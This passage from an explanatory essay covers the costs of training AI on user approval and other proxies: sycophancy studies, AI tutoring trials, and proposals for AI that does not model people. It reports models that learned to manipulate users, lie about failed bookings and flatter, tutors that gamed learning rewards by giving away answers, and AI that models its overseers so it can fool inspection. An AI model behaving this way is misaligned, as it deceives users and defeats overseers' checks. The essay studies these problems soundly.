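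To satisfy people, a system would need to know, among other things, how they differ. This model learned some of this and used it to get better ratings. Its harmful behaviour was also hard to detect, because it did not affect the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The team's remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking customers out of booking instead.

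The experiment shows that a few users who reward harm are enough to teach a model harmful behaviour, and that the average user might never notice. It can't show how often real people would reward harm, because the models were small and the simulated users were exaggerated.

### How flattery affects people

Experiments have since compared what people think of flattering chatbots with how those chatbots affect them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

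In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

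The experiment measured people's intentions just after a single chat, and those intentions may fade. Nobody else knows who was right in a private quarrel, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident. In two further experiments, though, participants imagined themselves in disputes where the crowd had blamed the person they were playing, and flattery had an even larger effect. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system made no significant difference.

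*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group used no chatbot. People felt better after talking to the flattering version than to the neutral one, and found it more helpful and understanding. Yet after three weeks the groups' general emotional well-being did not differ. Users of the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although they spent as much time with other people.

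This is close to a direct measurement of the error in the formula. Each conversation was rated higher, but the lasting benefit was zero or slightly negative. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use.

Users may also fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with the help of two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The more sycophantic one misled them, but most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both equally helpful and reliable. A developer comparing those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the less sycophantic chatbot.

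### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. The study, led by Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, get them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

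In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Among these, ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then feeling that it wasn't really theirs. Users who had acted against their values often expressed regret, so ratings seem to be lower when users have noticed the harm.

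The comparison is limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from Claude, the share that undermined users' autonomy neither rose nor fell much. A developer can therefore remove much of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

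More recent evidence suggests that targeted training can reduce flattery. Anthropic examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Anthropic used the findings to make training data for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other areas.

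The 9% cannot be compared with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because the Reddit posts in their study all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. But both teams used automated judges, so AI systems can evidently recognise a good deal of flattery. GPT-4o probably had much of this knowledge in April 2025, but its reward reflected too little of it.

### Asking later

OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating should contain less error, since by then the user may know whether the advice worked. In the example with equal variances, if waiting halves the error variance, the real share of an apparent gain rises from one-half to two-thirds.

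But waiting helps only if people find out what went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, and they might still approve of the advice a year later. Over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people came to feel more understood by the flattering chatbot and were not put off by it.

Later ratings are also scarcer, and they depend on whatever else has happened to the user since. A system trained on them may even have more opportunity to influence the person giving the rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and did not find much more harmful behaviour than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

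### Asking what people want on reflection

Another remedy is to ask people what they want to see instead of recording how they react. Some of the best evidence comes from social media, where platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X). They collected the top ten posts from each user's engagement-based feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

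Posts in the engagement-based feed were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. People liked the feed's posts slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked its political posts less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that this feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

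The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. People who are asked what they want may partly ask for agreement, which a flattering chatbot also provides.

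This narrowing may be avoidable. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil posts from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell a lot and the share of posts from the reader's own side did not rise. That rule reflects the designers' judgement as well as the users'. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their choices resembled an engagement-based feed even less than a random selection did, yet they included about as much material from across the political divide.

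What people engage with still differs from what they say they prefer. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which X was more likely to show people posts that conflicted with their stated values than posts that matched them. Platforms may be able to do better without losing users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension and, according to its title, found less polarisation without a loss of engagement. But of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and they may not be typical.

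### Expert review and penalties for agreement

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try new models before release, and give more weight to its testers' opinions. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good. The testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they had not identified it as flattery, and experts would probably not detect, in a few dozen conversations, a model that behaves badly with only 2% of users.

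Expert approval is a proxy too. Williams and colleagues point out that paid reviewers can also be misled, although a model usually has no information about the particular reviewer and so can't exploit that person's weaknesses. Experts may also share tastes that users don't have. If they all prefer a reserved style, a model trained on their judgement will be reserved with users who want warmth.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the example where agreement earned one extra point, the penalty would be one point. This works best where someone can check the facts, because the system has to detect when the user's belief is false. Penalizing all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with people who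 are right. When someone asks whether to forgive a sister, there may be no correct answer to check the reply against.

### In defence of approval

Every alternative to training on user approval gives someone other than the user more say over what is good for that user. An adult can reasonably want encouragement after a bad day, and a company doesn't need to correct that. OpenAI itself pointed out that "a single default can't capture every preference" among hundreds of millions of people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery in about 9% of the discussions it analysed, including worries that constant validation isolates people. But other users valued the support, and some defended it by citing principles of psychotherapy.

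Ibrahim and colleagues' final experiment gives this defence some support. They had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have knowingly put company ahead of advice. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people might give high ratings to conversations in which they hand over their decisions because they have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

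The defence is weaker when the chatbot affects the judgement it is supposed to respect. Cheng and colleagues' participants became more convinced that they were right, perhaps partly because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose between unlabelled chatbots after only three exchanges with each. To better test their considered preference, researchers would first tell them how each style tends to affect people. If most still chose flattery, a developer would have a much stronger reason to provide it.

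Approval is also more reliable on some subjects than on others. Users know when a reply is too long or doesn't answer their question, so a thumbs-down for either reason is good evidence. They are worse at judging a legal argument, or an account of a quarrel that leaves out the other person's side. A developer could give ratings more weight where users are good judges. Setting the weights would require following up with some users on each subject and comparing their ratings with what happened to them. The developer would also have to repeat this for new models, since each might earn approval without helping in a different way.

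## Tutors meant to produce understanding

The developer of a tutoring program can collect ratings from users, but can also test pupils' abilities. A test only works if pupils can't pass it without understanding the material, for example by asking an AI for the answers.

### Evidence of understanding

Teachers judge whether pupils understand by what they remember, how they explain their reasoning, and whether they can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, which psychologists call transfer. Each kind of evidence can mislead. A pupil may remember that dividing by a fraction means turning it upside down and multiplying, without knowing why. Pupils can also memorise an explanation. Transfer is harder to fake, but a pupil who understands the mathematics will still fail if she misreads the question. A tutor therefore has to infer understanding from a series of answers, any of which could be a fluke.

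Many tutoring programs make this inference with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats a skill as something a pupil has either mastered or not, and keeps a running estimate of the probability of mastery. The method needs four numbers for each skill: the probability p that a pupil has mastered it beforehand, the chance s that a pupil who has mastered it slips and answers wrongly, the chance g that one who hasn't guesses correctly, and the chance of learning the skill at each attempt. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

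p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Suppose p is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. A correct answer comes from mastery with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and from a lucky guess with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the estimate rises to 0.36/0.48, or 0.75. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.08. The program then raises the estimate because the pupil may have learned from the attempt. If the chance of learning is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.775, and a second correct answer takes it to 0.94.

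If an AI supplied the answer, a pupil is certain to be right whether or not they have mastered the skill, so the estimate stays at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. A program that doesn't account for the AI will still raise it to 0.75, and after three such answers its estimate will exceed 98% for a skill the pupil may not have. If the program accounts for half of all pupils copying from an AI but can't tell which ones, one correct answer should raise the estimate to about 0.51.

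In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on the final, which the professor held in person under supervision. The final may have been harder, but many students dropped the course rather than take it, which probably raised the final's average.

Knowledge tracing needs only a few answers from each new pupil once its four numbers have been estimated from many pupils' answers to the same kind of problem. But "mastery" here only means being likely to get that kind of problem right. A pupil who has memorised the rule for dividing fractions counts as having mastered the skill, even without understanding why the rule works.

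### Feeling that one has learned

Asking pupils how much they learned would be easier, but their answers can be wrong. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, in which students work on problems themselves. Both groups got the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

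In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers says that students leave a superstar lecturer's class feeling that they have learned, but won't remember the material an hour later. Some students complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. Rewarding an AI tutor for how much pupils say they have learned would give it an incentive to deliver smooth lectures.

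Broader evidence from course surveys points the same way. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, though this is only an association. But in a randomised trial with medical students, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The trial suggests that students at this stage may be better at judging their own learning. If students' feeling of learning is misleading in some groups and not others, a developer can't correct for it by a fixed amount and would need test results from each group to know how far to trust it.

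### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest example of a proxy diverging from its target comes from a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in PNAS, reports the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and some without AI.

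KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results for both versions, compared with pupils who had no AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | no difference |

Both chatbots improved practice scores, the guarded one much more so, but neither led to better exam scores than working alone. In the abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues say they think pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who had AI help, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

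The guarded tutor's result is more instructive for designing a reward. The tutor did not give pupils the answers, but their practice scores still stopped measuring what they knew, presumably because a good enough series of hints will get almost anyone through a problem.

Plain chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI, and all then took a test without it. The group not allowed AI averaged 56.3%, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. This first test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations.

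The essays show why the timing matters. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but AI had written part of some of them. Everyone wrote a second essay a week later without help, and the AI group's were still rated 0.24 standard deviations higher, a difference that AI-written text can't explain.

The contrast with Turkey is probably due largely to how students used the chatbot. The undergraduates most often asked it to explain concepts, whereas the Turkish pupils were doing exercises whose answers it could supply. The few undergraduates who had AI do the writing submitted better first essays but lost that advantage a week later. However, they were only 9% of those who used AI, perhaps seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way. Students in the AI group also enjoyed the work 11% more, so learning and enjoyment don't have to conflict.

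### LearnLM in British schools

Google built LearnLM by fine-tuning a general model for teaching. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a platform for mathematics lessons, tested it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, and a person checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

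| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils tutored by LearnLM outscored those given a written hint by almost 28 points on the repeated question, but by 10 on the next unit, where they faced a new topic with no help. Much of the apparent benefit of a tutoring session was therefore help with that one question. A developer who only retested the same question would also have concluded that LearnLM and the human tutors were about equally good, since pupils in both groups got nearly everything right.

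LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next unit is less certain. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's, and the estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. The comparison is also between a human tutor alone and a human tutor supervising an AI that drafts the messages. The supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unedited. The most common reason for editing was pacing, which accounted for 44% of the edits. LearnLM would keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had lost patience.

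### A term in Sierra Leone

A later and longer trial, *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026), randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils, to continue as usual or to spend half their lessons using a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, because the trial assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils.

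Pupils who started with stronger mathematical skills benefited more. Each standard deviation of initial skill added 0.195 to the effect, which implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The team suspects that low motivation and weak reading hold weaker pupils back, and says that greater accuracy or better explanations from the AI won't fix this by themselves. Teachers also set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the trial tested this way of running lessons as much as it tested the chatbot.

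### Fifty-two causal studies

These trials belong to a small group of studies whose designs can establish cause and effect. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, found 52 such papers, up from 20 in March. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that the review drew on a collection of 1,686 papers, so only about 3% of the research could show whether AI had an effect. Pupils tended to learn more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that AI improves pupils' performance while they have access to it, but has mixed effects after they lose access.

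Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, gives a bleak account of the November review, reporting that most AI tools don't help students learn and that those made for education aren't necessarily better than general chatbots. Deming, who read 75 studies, is more hopeful. He counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The studies cover writing and getting feedback as well as learning, and aren't limited to schools.

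Researchers might be leaving disappointing results unpublished. Of the 14 studies that Deming could confirm had registered their plans in advance, nine were positive, almost the same share as in the full list. This is weak reassurance, because with only 14 studies the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies, don't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

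### Understanding as the reward

Some researchers have tried to train AI tutors directly on how much their pupils learn. Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than real pupils could supply, so a second language model plays the pupil. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, in which the simulated pupil tried the same problem again after the lesson with the whole conversation still in view. The tutor could earn the reward most easily by stating the answer, so the researchers had to subtract a penalty when it did.

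Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the lesson, the student model gets a new problem that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can see what it wrote itself during the lesson, while the tutor's words are hidden. The student attempts this new problem 16 times without the lesson and 16 times with its own notes from it. If the share it gets right rises from a to b, the reward is

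(b − a) / (1 − a)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the lesson achieved. If the student goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10, the reward is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5. If it gets worse, the reward is simply b − a, a negative number. Long-winded lessons earn somewhat less. Another model also checks the conversation, and if the tutor said anything false or gave away the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead.

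Training raised the average gain of the largest tutor, a 27-billion-parameter model, from 0.22 to 0.29 on problems it had not seen, but gain is a poor measure of tutoring. Two older models that gave away the answer in 83% and 93% of lessons still scored 0.13 and 0.14, because the student model works out a good deal for itself. A small tutor trained without the checks for errors and giveaways gave away the solution in 61% of lessons, compared with 31% when trained with them, yet its gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 instead of 0.25. The student model did about as well whether it had constructed the solution or copied it into its notes.

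So even a test on a new problem, with the tutor's words removed, didn't distinguish teaching from telling. That required a separate rule against telling, which came from what educational researchers already believed about good teaching.

The training did produce some good teaching that nobody had asked for. The share of the large tutor's moves that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%. But the tutor stopped setting independent work. Human tutors withdraw their help as a pupil improves, and the benefit appears over several problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor was not rewarded for preparing students for later work.

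Other models scored the results. On one set of real tutoring conversations, one scoring model rated the tutor's replies above a human teacher's 82% of the time before training and 89% after. On a second set, the figure fell from 84% to 82%. No pupil has yet taken an exam after lessons with this tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also had not tested their tutor on real students, and acknowledged that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of transfer.

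### Mistakes that pupils make

This method depends on a realistic simulated student, because one that learns from any explanation will reward the tutor for any explanation. Macina and colleagues report that models told to act confused make "performative errors" and learn unnaturally well. They therefore used a fairly weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not ask it to play a role, so that its mistakes would be real.

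Those mistakes are genuine, but they may differ from a child's. Many children add 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and get 2/5, because they see a fraction as two separate whole numbers. A small language model was trained on thousands of correct worked examples and is more likely to lose track halfway through a long problem. A tutor that has learned to catch the model's mistakes may not recognise the child's. Macina and colleagues accept that language models lack children's working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions. Their student model also can't forget anything, and only the text in its context changes during the lesson, so the reward measures something closer to taking good notes than to learning.

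Binz and colleagues found that post-training tends to make models worse at predicting human responses, so stronger models aren't necessarily better at playing students. Training a simulator on records of real students looks more promising. *StudentSim* (2026) did this for chess and rewarded a tutor according to the quality of the move its simulated student made after reading the advice. People rated the resulting tutor higher on all three of the study's scales than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. This is indirect evidence that training with realistic simulated students produces better tutors, but ratings of a tutor are open to the same doubts as ratings of a lecture. *PEARL* (2026) instead models what the simulated student knows separately from what it decides to do.

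There is little direct evidence on whether simulated students make the same mistakes as real ones, though it would not be hard to collect. Eedi links wrong answers on its multiple-choice questions to particular misconceptions. Researchers could give the same questions to a simulated student and compare how often it and real pupils choose each wrong answer, then check whether the same explanations correct the mistakes of both.

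### What a general model already knows about teaching

A general model already has subject knowledge and can explain clearly. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17%, compared with about 2% for those with none. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who had the human tutors' help. In the British trial, LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and a review of the ones supervisors had changed found only five factual errors.

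General models also contain a good deal of knowledge about teaching, but don't apply it unless told to. Macina and colleagues tested several of them on simulated lessons based on real transcripts, scoring, among other things, how hard the tutor pushed students to reason rigorously. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1. When the prompt described what the scoring rewarded, it scored 0.92, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0.31 to 0.83. Some of the improvement came from giving the models the same criteria the judge used. Even so, a page of instructions raised rigour more than reinforcement learning had for the specialised tutor, which scored 0.44 with the plain prompt. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, so what began as goal-specific training is now part of a general product.

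The training text includes research on children's errors with fractions, but a tutor also has to know which error led to a particular pupil's wrong answer. LearnLM's prompt included the pupil's answer and notes explaining the misconception that usually produces it. Bastani and colleagues' guarded tutor relied on hints from teachers. Neither trial tested a version without this material, so nobody knows how much worse a current model would do if it had to work it out alone. Teachers need some time to write such notes for each question, but the same notes can be used for every pupil who gets it wrong.

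A tutor has to learn about each pupil from the pupil. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, and one supervisor missed being able to greet a child she had already helped twice. Storing each pupil's history would easily fix that, and knowledge tracing can estimate a skill from only a few answers. It is harder to judge when a particular 14-year-old has had enough questions, and this was the main thing the human supervisors had to add.

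As with lasting relief from depression, reading cannot replace a delayed test. Such tests are easier to interpret than a happiness survey, since the answers are right or wrong whatever the pupil feels about them. The main drawback is the wait, and a model may be replaced before even a short trial ends. After six weeks, Google replaced the version of Gemini that the pupils in Sierra Leone were using.

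## Proposals for AI that does not model people

A tutor has to know how pupils go wrong, but a system that proves theorems seems to need no psychology. If goals about minds require much more knowledge of minds than other goals do, developers with other goals should be able to leave that knowledge out. Some researchers have proposed doing so for safety, and their proposals offer a way to test this claim. If leaving people out of a world model is hard, or makes the model much worse at other things, then general modelling must supply much of this knowledge anyway.

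### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) pointed out that most approaches to AI safety had systems learn people's preferences from what they say, do or approve of. They used "human model" for anything learned this way and for models of other aspects of human thinking. They called for more work on systems without such models, but granted that their arguments were not decisive.

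One of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments is that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI does not model the people checking it. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design the public transport of a new city and judge its proposals by looking at them. A system that knows nothing about the engineers can hardly aim at their approval except by designing well, whereas a system that models them can also produce designs that merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

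As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the system learns what engineers like, and they now approve 80% of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.45/0.85, or 53%, so inspection adds almost nothing to the original 50%. Knowing about people might also improve the designs, since people will ride the trains, but the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to 80% to bring the probability back to 82%.

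Even if an AI does not model people, engineers who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the system will gradually favour versions whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in an AI that does model people, because it acts only when someone revises the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

They also think that programming errors would do more harm in a system that knew a lot about people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of an objective about solving puzzles, the system would avoid solving puzzles, but the same mistake in an objective built on human preferences would make it seek out whatever people most want to avoid. Even with a harmless objective, a good psychological model would help a faulty system predict how to manipulate its overseers and which loopholes they would miss.

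### Science-only training and the mindblind design

The simplest way to stop an AI from modeling people is to leave them out of its training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A related idea is to train a system only on science and mathematics and use it for technical problems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that such a narrow system can be very useful. It is less clear that a system could learn general scientific reasoning without learning it from scientists.

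The "mindblind" design restricts what a system may represent rather than what it may read. Arbital's *Mindcrime* calls it "behaviorism" and describes a limited AI that uses only a narrow class of simple models for other minds, and possibly even for itself. Such a system might treat the passengers in a station as a flow with an average speed, without representing what any of them wants.

The restriction could be hard to enforce. If designers block the obvious ways of modelling people, but the system would still do better by predicting people, it will tend to find the nearest method that the rules allow. An extreme example from Arbital is an approved model of gravity whose moving bodies secretly encode a person. The danger is smaller if predicting people would not help the system, so the design suits protein chemistry better than public transport.

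### What such a system would lose

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well. Somebody has to state the task completely, and explicit statements usually leave out things that people care about. The engineers would have to write down that passengers dislike waiting in the rain and want to feel safe at night, along with everything else a human designer takes for granted. Whether a system that can prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom makes the future better also depends on what people do with the results.

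Human oversight is a further difficulty because it can teach a system about people. Developers can train a system on results alone, for example by checking whether its proofs are valid, which gives it little information about people. But the results may not show whether the system reached them in an acceptable way. If people also judge its reasoning and reward the parts they approve of, the system learns what people find convincing. Developers of a physics system would therefore have to choose between supervising its reasoning closely and keeping it from learning about its supervisors. Developers of a system that writes advertisements hardly face this choice, because the system has to learn about people to do its job.

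Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide which early on. Most developers have in effect already chosen to model people, by pretraining on text that people wrote.

### Reading the instructions on a toaster

The main argument that a capable AI system cannot avoid modelling people is that it constantly deals with things people have made. Arbital uses the example of reading the directions on a toaster oven, which involves working out what the writer was trying to communicate. To understand "do not cover while in use", a reader has to realise that the writer is worried about fire and is thinking of things like tea towels. Laws, contracts and computer programs require the same kind of reading. Kumar and Garrabrant accept a version of this argument, and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people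 who set them. For instance, an exam question usually includes everything needed to answer it, and a candidate who knows this has an advantage.

This argument shows that a broad world model will contain some knowledge of minds, but perhaps not much. To follow the toaster's instructions, a system needs to know that the writer wants the reader to make toast safely and assumes the reader can find a socket, but not whether a hot breakfast would cheer up somebody who has just lost a job. A system could understand every printed manual and still be unable to predict who will be more satisfied with life in a year.

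Writers generally know what they mean and choose their words so that readers can understand it. People are less reliable judges of what will make them happy, so a system can't learn that just by understanding what they say correctly.

### Beliefs and emotions in base models

Language models offer some evidence of how much knowledge of minds comes with learning to predict text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested models on the false-belief task, which psychologists have long used with children. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back and "goes to get the wine from the". A model that keeps track of what David knows should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge".

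The researchers tested two families of models on 192 such passages, using versions saved at many points during pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, and they performed at chance regardless of size. Among the Olmo2 models, the smallest did not improve, and only those with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, late in pretraining. The ability therefore required both a large enough model and a great deal of training text.

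It was also fragile. At the end of pretraining, the two larger models did better than chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence read "David thinks the wine is in the". When that sentence instead said that he went to get the wine, they did worse than chance. The word "thinks" made them more likely to predict the old location, even when David had watched Marta move the bottle. Perhaps writers tend to use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs, and a model can learn this pattern without tracking who saw what. The largest model also tended to predict that Marta, who had moved the wine herself, thought it was still in the garage.

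The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned where objects were before it learned what people believed about them, so a developer could have stopped training when it described scenes fairly well but was still poor at inferring beliefs. This is some evidence that a model can have the first kind of knowledge without the second. But the ability to track beliefs began to appear as these models got better at predicting text, even though nobody had trained them to do it. Post-training then improved the largest model's performance on the passages without "thinks". Today's leading models are much larger and were trained on more text, so they probably track beliefs better.

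Knowledge about emotion seems to appear earlier. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo stands beside a small urn. Keeman gave these scenes and 96 neutral ones to six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity.

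Using activity from the first 40% of each network's layers, the classifiers separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly and were nearly as good at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed. Given a grief scene and a scene of another kind, a classifier should score the grief scene higher at least 93% of the time. Base models did slightly better than the assistants built from them, so post-training had not created the ability. Keeman also copied internal activity from one scene into a model's processing of another. This shifted the model's answer towards the first scene's emotion in roughly half of the attempts, which suggests that the models use the information.

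Keeman wrote all the scenes alone, and no panel of readers checked them. The near-perfect score may also mean that the task was easy. Keeman ruled out the possibility that the classifier was only detecting rich detail, because it did not misclassify 24 neutral stories that were equally detailed. But those stories may have been less eventful, so the classifier could have been detecting that something important had happened. Recognising grief in a scene written to convey it is also much easier than finding out how a particular widow feels or what would help her.

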